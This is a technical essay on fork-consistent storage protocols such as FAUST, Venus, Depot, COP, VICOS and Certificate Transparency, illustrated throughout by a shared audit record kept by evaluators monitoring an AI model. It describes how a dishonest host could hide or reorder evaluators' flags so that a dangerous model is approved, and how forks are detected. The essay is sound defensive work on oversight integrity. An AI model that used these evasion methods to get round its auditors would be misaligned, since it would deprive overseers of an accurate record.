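For an audit, this outcome could be worse than a delay. If B's entry was a flag, A has signed off without seeing it. The protocol has still worked correctly, since the flag wasn't yet in the record. Under a lock, A would have missed its deadline but would have seen the flag before deciding. Monitors that mainly want to avoid approving a dangerous model should probably prefer the lock, at least for the read just before a sign-off. Routine entries matter less, and a failed attempt there requires little more than a second try.

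In the first protocol, Linear, any two overlapping operations can collide, even if they involve different files. In the second, Concur, only operations on the same file can collide, but with n monitors each operation carries a table of n² numbers instead of a list of n. For twenty monitors that means 400 numbers instead of 20, which is still little data and worth carrying to have fewer failed entries.

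Writes need the second round. If B could enter its new report with a single message, that message would not reflect any read that A had made since B's previous entry. The host could then pretend that B's new report came before A's read, even though that read returned B's old report, and neither monitor would notice.

These protocols don't prevent two monitors from interrupting each other indefinitely. Majuntke and colleagues cite other researchers' techniques for making abortable operations wait-free, but these require some limits on network delay.

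Cachin and colleagues stated in 2007 that fork-linearizable storage cannot even be obstruction-free, but Majuntke and colleagues claim that it can. Storage is obstruction-free if an operation finishes whenever its monitor can work undisturbed for long enough. The two papers disagree because they use different definitions. The 2007 paper requires every operation to finish when the host is honest, however often other monitors interrupt it. A monitor that retries after each abort will finish once the others pause, but it may never finish if they don't.

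Majuntke and colleagues guarantee that aborts come only from real collisions if the host is honest. A dishonest host can abort B's flag every time B submits it and blame traffic from other monitors. The abort message contains no evidence of a competing operation, so B cannot tell whether the record is busy or the host is blocking the flag. To find out, B would have to ask the other monitors, over a channel the host doesn't control, whether they were using the record at those times.

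## FAUST: finishing now and learning later whether records agree

FAUST, short for Fail-Aware Untrusted Storage, lets every operation finish at once, so monitors don't have to wait for locks or retry after aborts. The monitor's software checks afterwards whether the result was sound. Cachin and colleagues presented the design in 2009 and published a fuller version in 2011. They had wikis, shared documents and source code in mind, so its use by AI monitors is again only an illustration.

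After an operation finishes, the monitor eventually receives one of two notices. A "stable" notice means certain other monitors have the same history up to that operation. A "fail" notice means the host has broken the protocol. FAUST is both linearizable and wait-free when the host is honest. Because of the impossibility results, it must therefore accept a guarantee weaker than fork-linearizability when the host lies.

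### Seven conditions

Cachin and colleagues define a fail-aware service by seven conditions:

1. If the host is honest, the record is linearizable.
2. If the host is honest, every operation finishes, whatever the other monitors do.
3. Even if the host is dishonest, the record is causally consistent. Nobody sees an entry without also being able to see the earlier entries that its author had written or read.
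4. Each monitor's operations carry increasing numbers, called timestamps, so that later notices can refer to them.
5. A fail notice appears only if the host really is faulty.
6. If an operation is stable for a group of monitors, they share one history up to that operation. If the group includes everybody, that history is linearizable.
7. For any two monitors that keep working, each finished operation of one eventually becomes stable for the other, or else all working monitors receive a fail notice.

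The fifth condition, accuracy, means a slow network or a crashed server never produces a fail notice. This matters because an evaluator who wrongly accuses a host may lose access to the model. The seventh, completeness, means a host cannot keep two working monitors in doubt forever. The condition sets no deadline, and it depends on the monitors having some channel of their own.

Both conditions assume honest monitors. In FAUST, a monitor that detects a fault alerts all the others, and they stop without checking the claim. A monitor that sided with the host could therefore halt an audit with one false alarm. Cachin and colleagues leave dishonest participants to later work, but suggest that participants could check one another's information about past operations. For an audit, it would make sense to require every alarm to include the signed versions that contradict each other. If the host also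 signs its replies, this evidence can convince outsiders too.

### What weak fork-linearizability permits

FAUST's guarantee under a dishonest host is called weak fork-linearizability. As before, each monitor needs a view that contains all its own completed operations and only correct answers. The other requirements are:

1. The view respects real time, except that the last operation of each monitor in the view may be out of place.
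2. If an operation is in the view, so is every write that causally precedes it, and the write comes first.
3. If two views share two operations by the same monitor, the views are identical up to the earlier of the two.

Cachin and colleagues illustrate the difference from fork-linearizability with the history from the first impossibility proof. In that history, A's first read does not return B's finished flag, but A's second read does.

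A's view must order the operations as first read, flag, second read. This puts the flag after the first read, even though that read began later. The exception allows this because the flag is B's last operation in A's view, but fork-linearizability has no such exception.

The host gains little from the exception. Suppose B now enters a follow-up and the host shows it to A. The flag is no longer B's last operation in A's view, so it has to come before A's first read. But that read missed the flag, so no valid view exists any more. Once the host has delivered one entry late, it must hide all of B's later entries from A or risk exposure.

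Suppose B enters a flag, C reads it and writes an assessment, and A reads the assessment. If A then opens B's file, the second requirement prevents the host from presenting it as empty. Fork-\*-linearizability, the earlier relaxation that also fails to avoid waiting, would allow this deception.

### USTOR: listing unfinished operations

FAUST runs on top of a storage protocol called USTOR, which exchanges three messages for each operation:

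1. **SUBMIT.** A sends the host a signed description of the operation with its timestamp. If A is writing, it includes the new contents.
2. **REPLY.** The host orders operations by the arrival of their SUBMIT messages and answers immediately. It sends the latest version that any monitor has committed, with that monitor's signature, and a list of operations that have begun but not yet committed. If A is reading, the host adds the file's contents and its author's latest committed version.
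3. **COMMIT.** A checks the reply, works out its own new version, signs it and sends it to the host. A's operation is then finished, and A does not wait for an answer.

If B's computer crashes after SUBMIT, B's operation stays on the list and A continues. Under the lock-step protocol, the same crash would stop everybody.

A version consists of two vectors with one entry per monitor. The timestamp vector V works like SUNDR's version numbers, and V[k] is its entry for monitor k. The digest vector M records the order of operations. M[k] is a hash of the whole sequence up to operation number V[k] by monitor k, computed step by step as

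D(ω₁, …, ωₘ) = H(D(ω₁, …, ωₘ₋₁) ‖ iₘ),

where iₘ identifies the monitor that performed operation ωₘ and ‖ joins two strings.

Version x is smaller than or equal to version y if two things hold:

- Vₓ[k] ≤ Vᵧ[k] for every monitor k.
- Wherever Vₓ[k] = Vᵧ[k], the digests Mₓ[k] and Mᵧ[k] are also equal.

Two versions are comparable if one of them is smaller than or equal to the other. An honest host never produces incomparable versions.

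The digests catch some lies that the timestamps miss. Suppose C has declared a version of the model and A has filed a report. B then submits a flag and C submits an approval. The host tells C that the flag came before the approval, but when A next reads the record, the host tells A that the approval came first:

| | C's version | A's version |
|---|---|---|
| Order according to the host | Declaration, report, flag, approval | Declaration, report, approval, flag, A's read |
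| Timestamps (A, B, C) | (1, 1, 2) | (2, 1, 2) |
| Authors covered by the digest for B | C, A, B | C, A, C, B |
| Authors covered by the digest for C | C, A, B, C | C, A, C |

The timestamps are consistent, since no number in C's version exceeds the corresponding one in A's. But the versions are incomparable because they have different digests for B at the same timestamp. Once A and C compare versions, they learn that the host lied about whether the approval came before the flag.

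Before committing, A checks the reply. The version in the reply must be at least as large as A's own last version and show the same timestamp for A. The list of unfinished operations may include at most one per monitor and none by A. Each listed operation must carry a valid signature with the expected timestamp, and evidence that the monitor that issued it had committed its own previous operation with the same history.

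If B has submitted a flag but not yet committed it, A may at this stage receive the flag's text without the version that B will sign for it. A can then compare its own version only with B's previous one, so the guarantee has to make an exception for each monitor's last operation.

Message size grows in proportion to the number of monitors. Cachin and colleagues give 64 bits for a timestamp and 256 bits for a digest as typical sizes, and at those sizes one version for twenty monitors takes 800 bytes. They leave open whether any protocol with these guarantees could avoid this growth.

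### Direct messages between monitors

USTOR alone would let a fork continue indefinitely, as SUNDR does. FAUST adds a layer of software on each monitor's machine that keeps the largest version received from each of the other monitors. When the monitor is idle, the software reads the others' files in turn, only to collect new versions and show that the monitor is still active.

If no new version from B arrives within a set time, A's software sends B a PROBE message over a channel the host does not control. B's software answers with a VERSION message containing a version from its own records. If that version is comparable with the largest one A knows, A stores it. Otherwise, A sends a FAILURE message to everyone and stops using the host.

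When the host hid B's flag under SUNDR, A might notice only that nothing new was arriving from B. With FAUST, A's software queries B automatically, and one reply is enough to expose the host.

A short time limit cannot cause a false accusation, because when it expires, a monitor only asks a question. Even if the host crashes just after A and B have finished their work, they can still confirm through direct messages that their histories agree.

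### Reading a stable notice

Cachin and colleagues explain the notices with Alice and Bob, who work in Europe, and Carlos, who is asleep in America. Alice finishes her tenth operation and receives the notice [10, 8, 3]. All three numbers refer to Alice's own operations. She agrees trivially with herself up to operation 10, with Bob up to operation 8, and with Carlos up to operation 3.

| Alice's operations | Stable for Bob | Stable for Carlos |
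|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 to 8 | Yes | Not yet |
| 9 and 10 | Not yet | Not yet |

Alice cannot tell whether Carlos is offline or the host is hiding his work. As she and Bob continue, the first two numbers rise and the third stays at 3. If the host is honest, the third catches up after Carlos reconnects. If it has forked the record, Alice, Bob and Carlos all eventually receive a fail notice.

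Now suppose all three are evaluators and operation 9 was Alice's read of Carlos's file, in which she found no objection to wider deployment. Once that read is stable for Carlos, she knows the host did not hide an objection he entered before it, but until then the host might have.

This suggests that Alice can act at once on anything she can easily reverse, such as running more tests, drafting a report or questioning the host. She should also publish a flag immediately, because waiting would only delay the warning. Before approving anything that others will rely on, she should read the files of everyone who might object and wait until those reads are stable for each of them. Even then, an objection made after her reads can come too late to affect her decision.

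The rule brings back some of the waiting that FAUST removed, but Alice chooses which decisions have to wait, and she can do other work in the meantime. Carlos doesn't have to be awake if his institution runs software that answers probes day and night on a machine the host doesn't control. But if his institution leaves the group for good, his number will never rise, and the others will have to agree to go on without him.

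### Acting on a false answer

A monitor using FAUST may act on a false answer before any notice arrives. Cachin and colleagues accept this risk as unavoidable with a dishonest host. FAUST tells the application which operations are stable, and those are safe. After a fail notice, the application can start a recovery procedure for the others. Cachin and colleagues leave the design of that procedure to the application.

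SUNDR leaves monitors exposed to the same danger and, unlike FAUST, doesn't notify them when the danger has passed. FAUST is therefore better for any decision that can wait. But no recovery procedure helps if the host has already published the model's weights because of a mistaken approval.

### Venus: the same idea on commercial storage

FAUST needs a server that runs its protocol. *Venus* (Shraer, Cachin and colleagues, 2010) adapts the idea to an unmodified commercial service, Amazon S3. The files stay on S3, while a separate program called the verifier tracks the order of operations. Nobody has to trust the verifier, which may run in the same cloud and collude with the storage provider.

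To write, a client stores the data on S3 under a new name, then sends the verifier that name and a hash of the data. To read, the client asks the verifier for the latest name and hash, fetches the data and checks that it matches the hash. Clients send each other signed emails only when they have received no updates through the verifier for some time.

Shraer and colleagues criticise FAUST's notices as hard to use because each client has to keep track of all the others, and no new operation can become stable for everyone once one client has crashed permanently. In Venus, an operation is "red" when it finishes and turns "green" once a majority of a core set of clients has confirmed it. The core set is a publicly known group whose members are often online. Venus guarantees that all green operations fit into one order, but it assumes that a majority of the core set never crashes permanently.

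The colours may not give a monitor enough information to decide whether to sign an approval. Suppose the core set is A, B and C, and the host hides C's flag from the other two. A's read of the record can turn green with B's confirmation alone, while C's flag stays red. The clients will eventually detect the fault, but A may have signed the approval by then. With FAUST's longer notice, A would have seen that C had not yet confirmed.

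The researchers tested Venus with clients in Haifa and S3 storage in the United States. They placed the verifier first on the clients' local network and then at MIT in Massachusetts. Operations on S3 alone took seconds. The local verifier added almost no delay, while the one at MIT added 450 to 550 milliseconds regardless of file size. With up to 50 client threads, throughput with a local verifier nearly matched that of S3 alone.

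They also simulated an attack in which the verifier hid two clients' operations from each other. The second client started at 09:26:30 and emailed the first ten seconds later because it had seen nothing from it. The first client detected the contradiction at 09:26:45, and the second received the alarm at 09:26:49. Both programs were running throughout and checked for messages every five seconds, so evaluators who rely on people reading their email would need much longer.

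### Depot: carrying on after a fork

After an alarm, FAUST and Venus clients stop using the host, and neither protocol merges the separated histories. Both also assume honest clients. *Depot* (Mahajan, Setty and colleagues, 2011) describes a storage system that removes both limits. Any number of servers and clients may misbehave, and the correct ones can keep exchanging entries.

Depot does this by giving up the single order of operations. Each entry carries its author's signature and a hash of the history the author had seen when writing it. Before accepting an entry, a recipient checks that it already has everything in that history. Entries can arrive through any server or directly from another client, and every client keeps a copy of the data it wrote.

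Suppose the host hides B's flag from A, and A enters an approval. The approval and the flag both build on C's declaration and A's report, but neither includes the other in its history. Under SUNDR, A and B would now be on separate branches permanently. Under Depot, the host has only delayed the flag, because B can send it directly to A, who accepts it because they already have the two entries it builds on. The record then contains both entries and shows that neither author had seen the other's.

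A dishonest monitor can still cause a fork by signing two incompatible entries. C might send A an approval and B an objection, each signed as the entry that directly follows C's declaration. When A and B exchange records, they find both signed entries. Depot then treats C as two authors from that point on and keeps both branches, each named after the hash of its first entry. A and B can include both branches in their own later histories.

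The two signed entries also prove that C misbehaved. Correct participants then accept C's later entries only if another participant certifies that it received them before learning of the fork. If k of n participants collude, the correct ones can observe at most (n − k)(2ᵏ − 1) forks, or 24 for ten participants with two colluders. Mahajan and colleagues expect far fewer in practice because the proofs spread quickly. No correct participant can be expelled, because expulsion requires contradictory statements signed by the accused.

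However, Depot guarantees only causal consistency even when everyone is honest, so A may read the record after B has finished entering a flag and still miss the flag. To limit such delays, each client regularly publishes the current time in a small file, much like SUNDR's time stamp box. If B's latest time is too old, A suspects that it is missing something and can try another server or contact B. This works only if their clocks roughly agree, and a faulty client can keep everyone suspicious by not updating its file.

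Mahajan and colleagues tested a slightly older version of Depot, without these time files, using eight clients and four servers on a local network. Writing a 10-kilobyte item took 10.4 milliseconds on average, compared with 3.1 for a basic version without the safeguards. At prices based loosely on those of cloud providers, 100 million such writes would cost $225.80 with Depot and $149.90 with the basic version. The same number of reads would cost about 2% more with Depot than with the basic version.

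In another test, they shut down all four servers after 220 seconds. The clients kept working by exchanging entries directly, and empty replacement servers started five minutes later and rebuilt their contents from the clients. An audit record kept this way could survive the host deleting its copy. In a further test, two of the eight clients began to fork their histories, and response times did not visibly change.

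If two entries in a rejoined record conflict, Depot returns both and leaves the choice to the application. As with SUNDR, A would still have to reconsider the approval. Depot has no stable notices, but monitors could get a similar assurance from the histories. If A posts an entry saying it intends to approve, and B's next entry includes that one in its history, A can be sure it has seen everything B had written up to that reply.

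## COP and VICOS: waiting only when operations conflict

FAUST and Depot avoid waiting by weakening the guarantee. The Conflict-free Operation verification Protocol, or COP, keeps full fork-linearizability. It aborts an operation only if another monitor's unfinished operation could change its result, and otherwise lets it finish at once. If B is halfway through filing a routine report and A wants to file another, neither result depends on the other, so A can finish without waiting for B. Cachin and Ohrimenko presented a first version of COP in 2014 and a revised one in 2018.

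COP works for any deterministic service, meaning one where the current state and the request determine the answer and the new state. Besides storing files, such a service could count queries, track open flags or enforce a rule about approvals. These audit uses are again only illustrations.

### What counts as a conflict

Write F(s, o) = (s′, r) for a service that starts in state s, carries out operation o, moves to state s′ and returns the answer r. Suppose o₁ is unfinished when a monitor wants to perform o₂. The answer to o₂ could come about in two ways:

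- With o₁ first: F(s, o₁) = (s′, r₁), then F(s′, o₂) = (s″, r₂).
- Without o₁: F(s, o₂) = (t, q).

Operation o₁ conflicts with o₂ in state s if r₂ ≠ q. The final states s″ and t may differ without causing a conflict, because only the answer to o₂ matters.

This relation is asymmetric. If A asks how many flags are open while B is still raising one, B's flag conflicts with A's question because it changes the number. If B raises a flag while A's question is unfinished, the question does not conflict with the flag, because B receives the answer "filed" either way.

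Two operations commute if both orders produce the same answers and the same final state. Commuting operations never conflict, but some operations that don't commute also don't conflict. For example, if two monitors overwrite the same status line, each receives "done" in either order, so there is no conflict, but the final text depends on which monitor wrote last. The 2014 version of COP allowed only commuting operations to run together. Cachin and Ohrimenko later adopted the more permissive conflict test from VICOS, a storage system that builds on COP.

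When several operations are unfinished, COP considers them as a sequence. A sequence μ conflicts with a sequence ρ if interleaving them in different ways, while keeping the order within each, can change the answers to the operations in ρ. Suppose B has raised a flag and then withdrawn it, and both operations are unfinished when A asks whether any flag is open. The answer is "no" before both operations and after both, but "yes" between them, so B's sequence conflicts with A's question.

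### One operation from start to finish

Under COP, every monitor keeps its own copy of the service's state and computes its own answers. The host only orders the operations and passes them on. When A performs an operation, the following happens:

1. A signs the operation and sends it to the host in an INVOKE message.
2. The host assigns it the next position in the record and sends back a REPLY. This lists the pending operations, which are all those that the host has ordered but not yet broadcast, with A's new one at the end.
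3. A checks the author's signature on each pending operation and extends its own hash chain through the list. If A already has a chain value for some position from an earlier reply, the new value must match it.
4. A tests whether the other monitors' pending operations conflict with A's own successful pending operations followed by the new one.
5. If there is no conflict, A computes the answer from its copy of the state and its own pending operations, leaving out everybody else's. If there is a conflict, A aborts the operation.
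6. A signs the operation, its position, the chain value and the outcome (success or abort), and sends them to the host in a COMMIT message. A can now use the answer and start another operation.
7. The host sends the committed operation to all monitors in a BROADCAST message, after it has broadcast everything with a lower position.
8. Each monitor confirms the operation by checking A's signature, the position and the chain value. It then applies the operation to its own copy of the state, unless A aborted it.

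If any check fails, the monitor stops using the host.

In step 5, A leaves out the other monitors' pending operations because those monitors may abort them, or a dishonest host may present them to other monitors in a different order. If there is no conflict, A's answer is correct in all these cases. Unlike a FAUST answer, it is therefore consistent with everything in A's view as soon as it arrives.

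COP has no messages between monitors, so A and B still need another channel to compare chain values and discover a fork.

### A query budget with seven units left

Cachin and Ohrimenko illustrate conflicts with a counter that cannot fall below zero. The operation add(x) raises the counter by x and always returns TRUE. If the counter holds at least x, the operation dec(x) lowers it by x and returns TRUE. Otherwise, dec(x) leaves the counter unchanged and returns FALSE.

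As an illustration, suppose the counter in an audit is a budget of test queries that the monitors share, with one unit standing for a thousand queries. Everyone has confirmed a balance of 7 units, and A sends the requests below. The second and third rows are consecutive requests in one scenario, and each of the other two rows is a separate scenario.

| A's request | Others' pending requests | Answer if those count | Answer if they don't | Result |
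|---|---|---|---|---|
| add(3) | dec(10) | TRUE | TRUE | Succeeds |
| dec(5) | add(3) | TRUE, from 10 units | TRUE, from 7 | Succeeds |
| dec(4), after the dec(5) above | add(3) | TRUE, from 5 units | FALSE, from 2 | Aborts |
| dec(5) | dec(2), dec(1) | FALSE, from 4 units | TRUE, from 7 | Aborts |

In the first row, A tops up the budget while B is trying to spend 10 units. The two requests don't commute, because B's request succeeds only if the top-up comes first. But A's answer is TRUE in either order, so A can go ahead. If instead the top-up were pending when B asked for 10 units, B would have to abort.

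The third row shows why A has to include its own unfinished requests in the test. Starting from 7 units, a request for 4 would succeed with or without the top-up. But A has already spent 5, so the request depends on whether the top-up goes through.

In the last row, either pending request alone would leave enough for A, since spending 2 leaves 5 units and spending 1 leaves 6. Together they leave only 4, so a test that compared A's request with each pending request separately would miss the conflict.

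An abort means that A cannot yet tell whether the budget is large enough and should try again once the pending requests have gone through. Cachin and Ohrimenko suggest that clients retry after a random delay or use a scheduler.

### Which audit operations conflict

The same test can sort the operations that monitors would probably want in a shared record:

| Operation | Answer | Pending operations that conflict with it |
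|---|---|---|
| File a report | "Filed" | None |
| Raise a flag | "Filed" | None |
| Declare a new version | "Recorded" | None |
| Count the reports | A number | Any new report |
| Approve if no flag is open | "Approved" or "refused" | A new flag when none is open, or the closing of the last open flag |
| Read the whole record | All entries | Any change |

The first three operations never conflict because their answers carry so little information. If filing a report also returned the updated record, it would conflict with every pending entry. Such a service should therefore keep its answers short.

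Suppose B has raised a flag that is still pending, and A submits "approve if no flag is open". A's approval aborts, and the host's reply includes B's signed flag, so A can read it before trying again. If the approval comes first, B's flag still goes through immediately, the record contains an approval followed by a flag, and A has to decide whether to withdraw the approval. A competing operation can never abort a flag, whereas in the abort protocols of Majuntke and colleagues, A's read could abort B's flag.

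The check and the approval have to be a single operation. If A listed the open flags in one operation and approved in another, B could raise a flag between the two without causing a conflict.

COP also provides better evidence of why an operation failed. A aborts only after checking signed requests from other monitors, so the host cannot simply claim that the record is busy. But the host can hold back B's COMMIT message and keep the flag pending indefinitely. It could also replay one of B's old requests, because the signature on an INVOKE message covers the operation and its author but not its position. Monitors could prevent such replays by numbering their requests and rejecting repeats.

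### Two earlier designs

COP builds on a shared-database protocol from *The Blind Stone Tablet* (Williams, Sion and Shasha, 2009), in which a provider stores and orders transactions for several clients without being able to read them. Each client keeps its own copy of the database, and the provider holds an encrypted log that reveals only the size and timing of transactions. A client tries a transaction on its copy, undoes it and sends the provider an encrypted description. The provider replies with the pending transactions, and the client commits only if none of them would have changed its transaction's outcome. The paper's prototype for MySQL processed tens of transactions per second with two clients.

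Cachin and Ohrimenko found that this protocol can give wrong answers. A client may start a transaction before its previous one has reached its own copy of the database, and so use an outdated state. The client also checks pending transactions one at a time, so in the last row of the budget table the protocol would allow A to spend 5 units when only 4 remain. The proof by Williams and colleagues covers the order in which clients apply transactions to their databases, but not the answers that clients may already have acted on.

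*SPORC* (Feldman, Zeller and colleagues, 2010), a system for group editing, instead lets every edit go through and has the clients' software adjust edits that conflict. Suppose Alice deletes the fourth letter of ABCDE while Bob deletes the second. If each program repeated the other's command unchanged, Alice would have ACE and Bob ACD. Bob's program therefore changes Alice's command to "delete the third letter", and both end up with ACE.

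This works well for text but not for approvals, because no adjustment can make A's approval take into account a flag that A hadn't seen. Feldman and colleagues recognise that some conflicts need human judgement, and suggest marking them in the history for somebody to resolve later. Their system guarantees only fork-\*-linearizability, which is slightly weaker than COP's guarantee. They also designed a way to recover from forks, but had not implemented it in their prototype.

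### VICOS: leaving the record with the host

COP requires every monitor to store the whole state and process every operation. That is easy for a few thousand short reports but harder for a large archive of test transcripts. VICOS, which Marcus Brandenburger, Christian Cachin and Nikola Knežević describe in *Don't Trust the Cloud, Verify*, leaves the state with the host. The monitors need only a short value called an authenticator, which identifies the entire state the way a digest identifies a file.

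The host proves its answers with an authenticated data structure, which handles each operation in three steps:

1. The host computes the answer and a proof.
2. The monitor checks both against the authenticator. If the operation changes the data, the monitor also computes the new authenticator.
3. The host updates its data.

VICOS sorts the entries by name and builds a hash tree over them, using the top value as the authenticator. Each entry's hash also covers the name of the next entry, so the host can prove that an entry doesn't exist. If the next name after "flag-07" is "report-01", the record contains no "flag-08". A monitor could use this to check whether a particular flag exists, but the proof applies only to the monitor's own branch.

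Each operation has an active phase and a passive phase. The active phase resembles COP, except that the host's reply also contains the answer, the proof, the latest signed authenticator and all operations A has missed since its last one. A checks everything, commits and uses the answer. The passive phase begins once all earlier operations have their authenticators. The host then sends A a proof for the current state, and A computes the new authenticator, signs it and sends it back. Until A does so, its operation remains pending for everybody else.

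Under VICOS, an operation takes five messages in total, however many monitors there are, whereas under COP the host sends every operation to every monitor. A VICOS monitor can also go offline between operations and catch up the next time it uses the record.

VICOS has a stricter test for conflicts than COP because it ignores the current state. It lets an operation proceed only if pending operations could not change its answer in any state. With 1,000 units in the budget, COP would let A spend 5 while B's request to spend 2 is pending. A budget service built on VICOS's protocol would abort A's request, because at some other balances B's spending would change the answer to it.

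Few pairs of operations conflict in the object store that VICOS protects. Clients can write, read, delete and list objects. A read conflicts only with a pending write or deletion of the same object, and a listing conflicts with any pending write or deletion. With two objects, 8 of the 49 possible pairs of operations conflict, while 22 do not commute. Writes never abort, so a monitor could always raise a flag by writing an object. Each flag would need its own name, however, because a second write to the same name replaces the first. The store also has no single operation for "approve if no flag is open", so monitors would have to define one.

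### What the checks cost

Cachin and Ohrimenko published no measurements for COP, but the VICOS team tested a prototype with a commercial storage service and compared it with direct, unprotected access to the same storage. The clients ran in Amsterdam, and the storage and the VICOS server were either in the same data centre or in Milan, with a round trip of about 20 milliseconds.

With one client in the same data centre, VICOS increased average read time by 16.2% and average write time by 24.0%. Data transferred per second fell by 15.8% for reads and 17.7% for writes. With storage in Milan, the relative overhead was about the same for small objects but disappeared for 1-megabyte objects.

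VICOS performed less well with many clients. When the server and clients were in the same data centre, throughput stopped rising at 32 clients, compared with 64 for direct access. With the server in Milan, it stopped rising at 8 clients, while direct access showed no limit up to 128. The prototype server handles requests one at a time, and each operation stays pending longer over a slower connection. But the simulated clients sent requests continuously, so a few dozen monitors who each add several entries a day would stay far below this limit.

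To measure conflicts, another test had sixteen clients read and write 64 objects, some much more popular than others. At the most uneven setting, about a fifth of all requests went to a single object. Every write succeeded under VICOS. Under the older rule, which aborts whenever operations don't commute, writes failed more often as requests became concentrated on fewer objects. Reads failed about equally often under both rules.

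All these figures come from a configuration unsuitable for an audit. To save time, the clients authenticated their messages with one shared secret key, so any client could have written entries in another's name. The prototype also supports individual signatures, including RSA, a common type that took about 5 milliseconds to sign a message, compared with less than 0.02 milliseconds for the shared key. A monitor signs twice before it gets its answer and once afterwards, so RSA would add roughly 10 milliseconds to the wait.

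### Dishonest and missing monitors

Both protocols assume that the monitors trust one another and follow the rules. Under COP, a monitor who colluded with the host could cause damage that the other monitors would not detect by comparing chain values. The chain covers each operation, its position and its author, but not whether it succeeded. Suppose C submits an approval, then signs one COMMIT message that reports success and another that reports an abort. If the host sends the first to A and the second to B, their copies of the record will differ even though their chain values match.

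Williams and colleagues had already described a fix for the same weakness in their own protocol. Each client signs with its own key and adds a value from a second hash chain to its entries. This second chain covers the outcomes of earlier transactions, and it lags behind the first because some outcomes are still unknown when a client commits. Monitors using COP could do the same, and C's two signatures would then prove that C had cheated.

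The danger is greater under VICOS, because monitors accept an authenticator signed by another monitor and don't recompute it themselves. If C conspired with the host, C could sign an authenticator for a state without B's flag, and the host could then give A a false proof that the flag doesn't exist. A would still have received B's signed operation, unless the host had also forked the record. Monitors should therefore keep their own list of flags. For a small record, COP seems the safer choice, since every monitor computes the state itself. The VICOS paper leaves dishonest clients to future work, and notes that the assumption that clients are trustworthy becomes hard to maintain in groups of hundreds.

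If an honest monitor B loses its connection after INVOKE but before COMMIT, the host cannot broadcast any later operation under COP. Other monitors can still file reports and raise flags, but nobody can confirm them, and any operation that conflicts with a pending one keeps aborting. VICOS has the same problem until B completes the passive phase, even if B already has its answer and has moved on to other work. The VICOS prototype also stops accepting new requests once 128 operations are pending, so one missing monitor could eventually halt the whole record.

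The VICOS paper suggests letting another client take over for B. That client can sign the new authenticator on B's behalf, or abort B's operation if B never committed it. If B comes back, it needs a new identity. In an audit, a monitor could misuse this power to cancel a flag, so the monitors might agree that whoever takes over must file the flag again, together with B's signed request.

### Sampled answers and missing proofs

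COP requires operations to be deterministic, which excludes the most obvious operation in an AI audit, asking the model a question. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. The monitors also lack the weights, so they could not recompute an answer even if the model's output were deterministic. They would have to record the prompt, settings and answer as data, as they would a report. COP would then help ensure that monitors on the same branch see the same transcript, but not that the declared model produced it.

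Monitors could still use operations that process recorded answers by fixed rules, such as counting the answers that a keyword filter marks as refusals. If another language model grades the answers, its grades would have to go into the record as data too.

Cachin and Ohrimenko prove that COP is linearizable with an honest host and fork-linearizable with a dishonest one, if an abort counts as a permitted answer. They also prove that no operation aborts if the host is honest and each client waits to start its operation until the previous one has reached the copy held by the client that issued it. The proofs assume ideal signatures and hash functions, and clients that never crash or cheat.

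VICOS supports its protocol with only an informal argument, and the general version appears to have a gap. It tests other monitors' pending operations against A's newest operation, but not against A's earlier pending ones. Suppose C has a pending entry that changes the model's status from "in service" to "suspended". A copies the status into its own summary, then reads the summary. The copy passes the test because it returns "done" whether or not C's entry comes first. The read also passes, since C's entry does not directly change A's summary. A therefore reads "in service", although the host ordered C's change before the copy and the correct answer is "suspended".

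COP would catch this because it tests A's two operations together. The object store in VICOS has no operation that copies one entry into another, so the problem doesn't arise there. If monitors added their own operations to VICOS, it could arise, and they would then need to adopt COP's test for the whole sequence.

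## Certificate Transparency: public logs, gossip and witnesses

In COP and VICOS, monitors cannot easily prove a fork to outsiders because the conflicting entries lack the host's signature. With a public log, the host regularly signs a short summary of the whole record. Anyone can check these summaries, including people who never add an entry.

The best-known system of this kind, Certificate Transparency (CT), protects secure websites. Such a site sends each browser that connects a certificate, in which a company called a certificate authority vouches for the site's encryption key. An intruder who obtains a false certificate can impersonate the site. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) describes how a 2011 attack on the authority DigiNotar led to the creation of CT. Authorities now submit their certificates to public logs, and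 site owners search the logs for certificates they never ordered.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical standards for the internet, issued the first specification, RFC 6962, in 2013. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (RFC 9162), by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, revised it, and is an experimental specification rather than a standard. It covers only website certificates, but notes that the same mechanism could log any kind of data, given a rule about what the log accepts. The audit records below are again an illustration.

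### Inclusion and consistency proofs

To check that a hash chain extends an older version, a monitor has to process every entry added since. CT logs use a Merkle tree instead, a hash tree like the one SUNDR builds over files. With H as the hash function and ‖ joining two strings, the log computes two kinds of value:

- for each entry, H(0 ‖ entry)
- for each pair of neighbouring values, H(1 ‖ left ‖ right)

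The leading 0 or 1 stops anyone from passing off a value inside the tree as an entry. If the number of entries isn't a power of two, the number in the left branch is the largest power of two below the total, and the right branch holds the rest.

Suppose the host keeps the audit record in such a log. The first three entries are C's declaration, A's report and B's flag, and four more follow. L1 to L7 are the hashes of the seven entries.

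| Value | Computed from | Entries covered |
|---|---|---|
| N12 | L1, L2 | C's declaration and A's report |
| N34 | L3, L4 | B's flag and entry 4 |
| N56 | L5, L6 | Entries 5 and 6 |
| N14 | N12, N34 | Entries 1 to 4 |
| N57 | N56, L7 | Entries 5 to 7 |
| R7, the root | N14, N57 | All seven |

An inclusion proof shows that the log contains a particular entry. For the flag, the host supplies L4, N12 and N57. B hashes the flag to get L3, then combines L3 with L4 to get N34, N34 with N12 to get N14, and N14 with N57 to get the root. If this root equals R7, the flag is in the log.

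A consistency proof shows that a newer log extends an older one. When the log had three entries, its root was R3 = H(1 ‖ N12 ‖ L3). To show that those entries haven't changed, the host sends A four values: L3, L4, N12 and N57. A first recomputes R3 from N12 and L3, then uses the same two values with L4 and N57 to recompute R7. If the host had replaced the flag, no value of L3 would produce both roots.

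According to Laurie and colleagues, a consistency proof in a log of n entries contains at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1 hashes. For a million entries, that is at most 21 hashes, or 672 bytes if each hash is 32 bytes.

An inclusion proof doesn't show that an entry is still current. Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* notes this limitation in the public directory of encryption keys he built on such a log. In an audit, the host could prove that the log contains A's approval without mentioning that A later withdrew it. Monitors therefore have to read every entry, which is easy for an audit record but burdensome for a log of all website certificates.

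### Signed heads and the merge delay

The log's operator regularly signs a log head, which contains the number of entries, the root and the time. Monitors download the entries, recompute the root and compare it with the signed one.

A busy log may take a while to add new entries to its tree. CT logs therefore return a signed receipt for each submission, a promise to include the certificate within a fixed period called the maximum merge delay, commonly 24 hours. The website can use its certificate at once, and anyone who has seen the receipt can demand an inclusion proof later.

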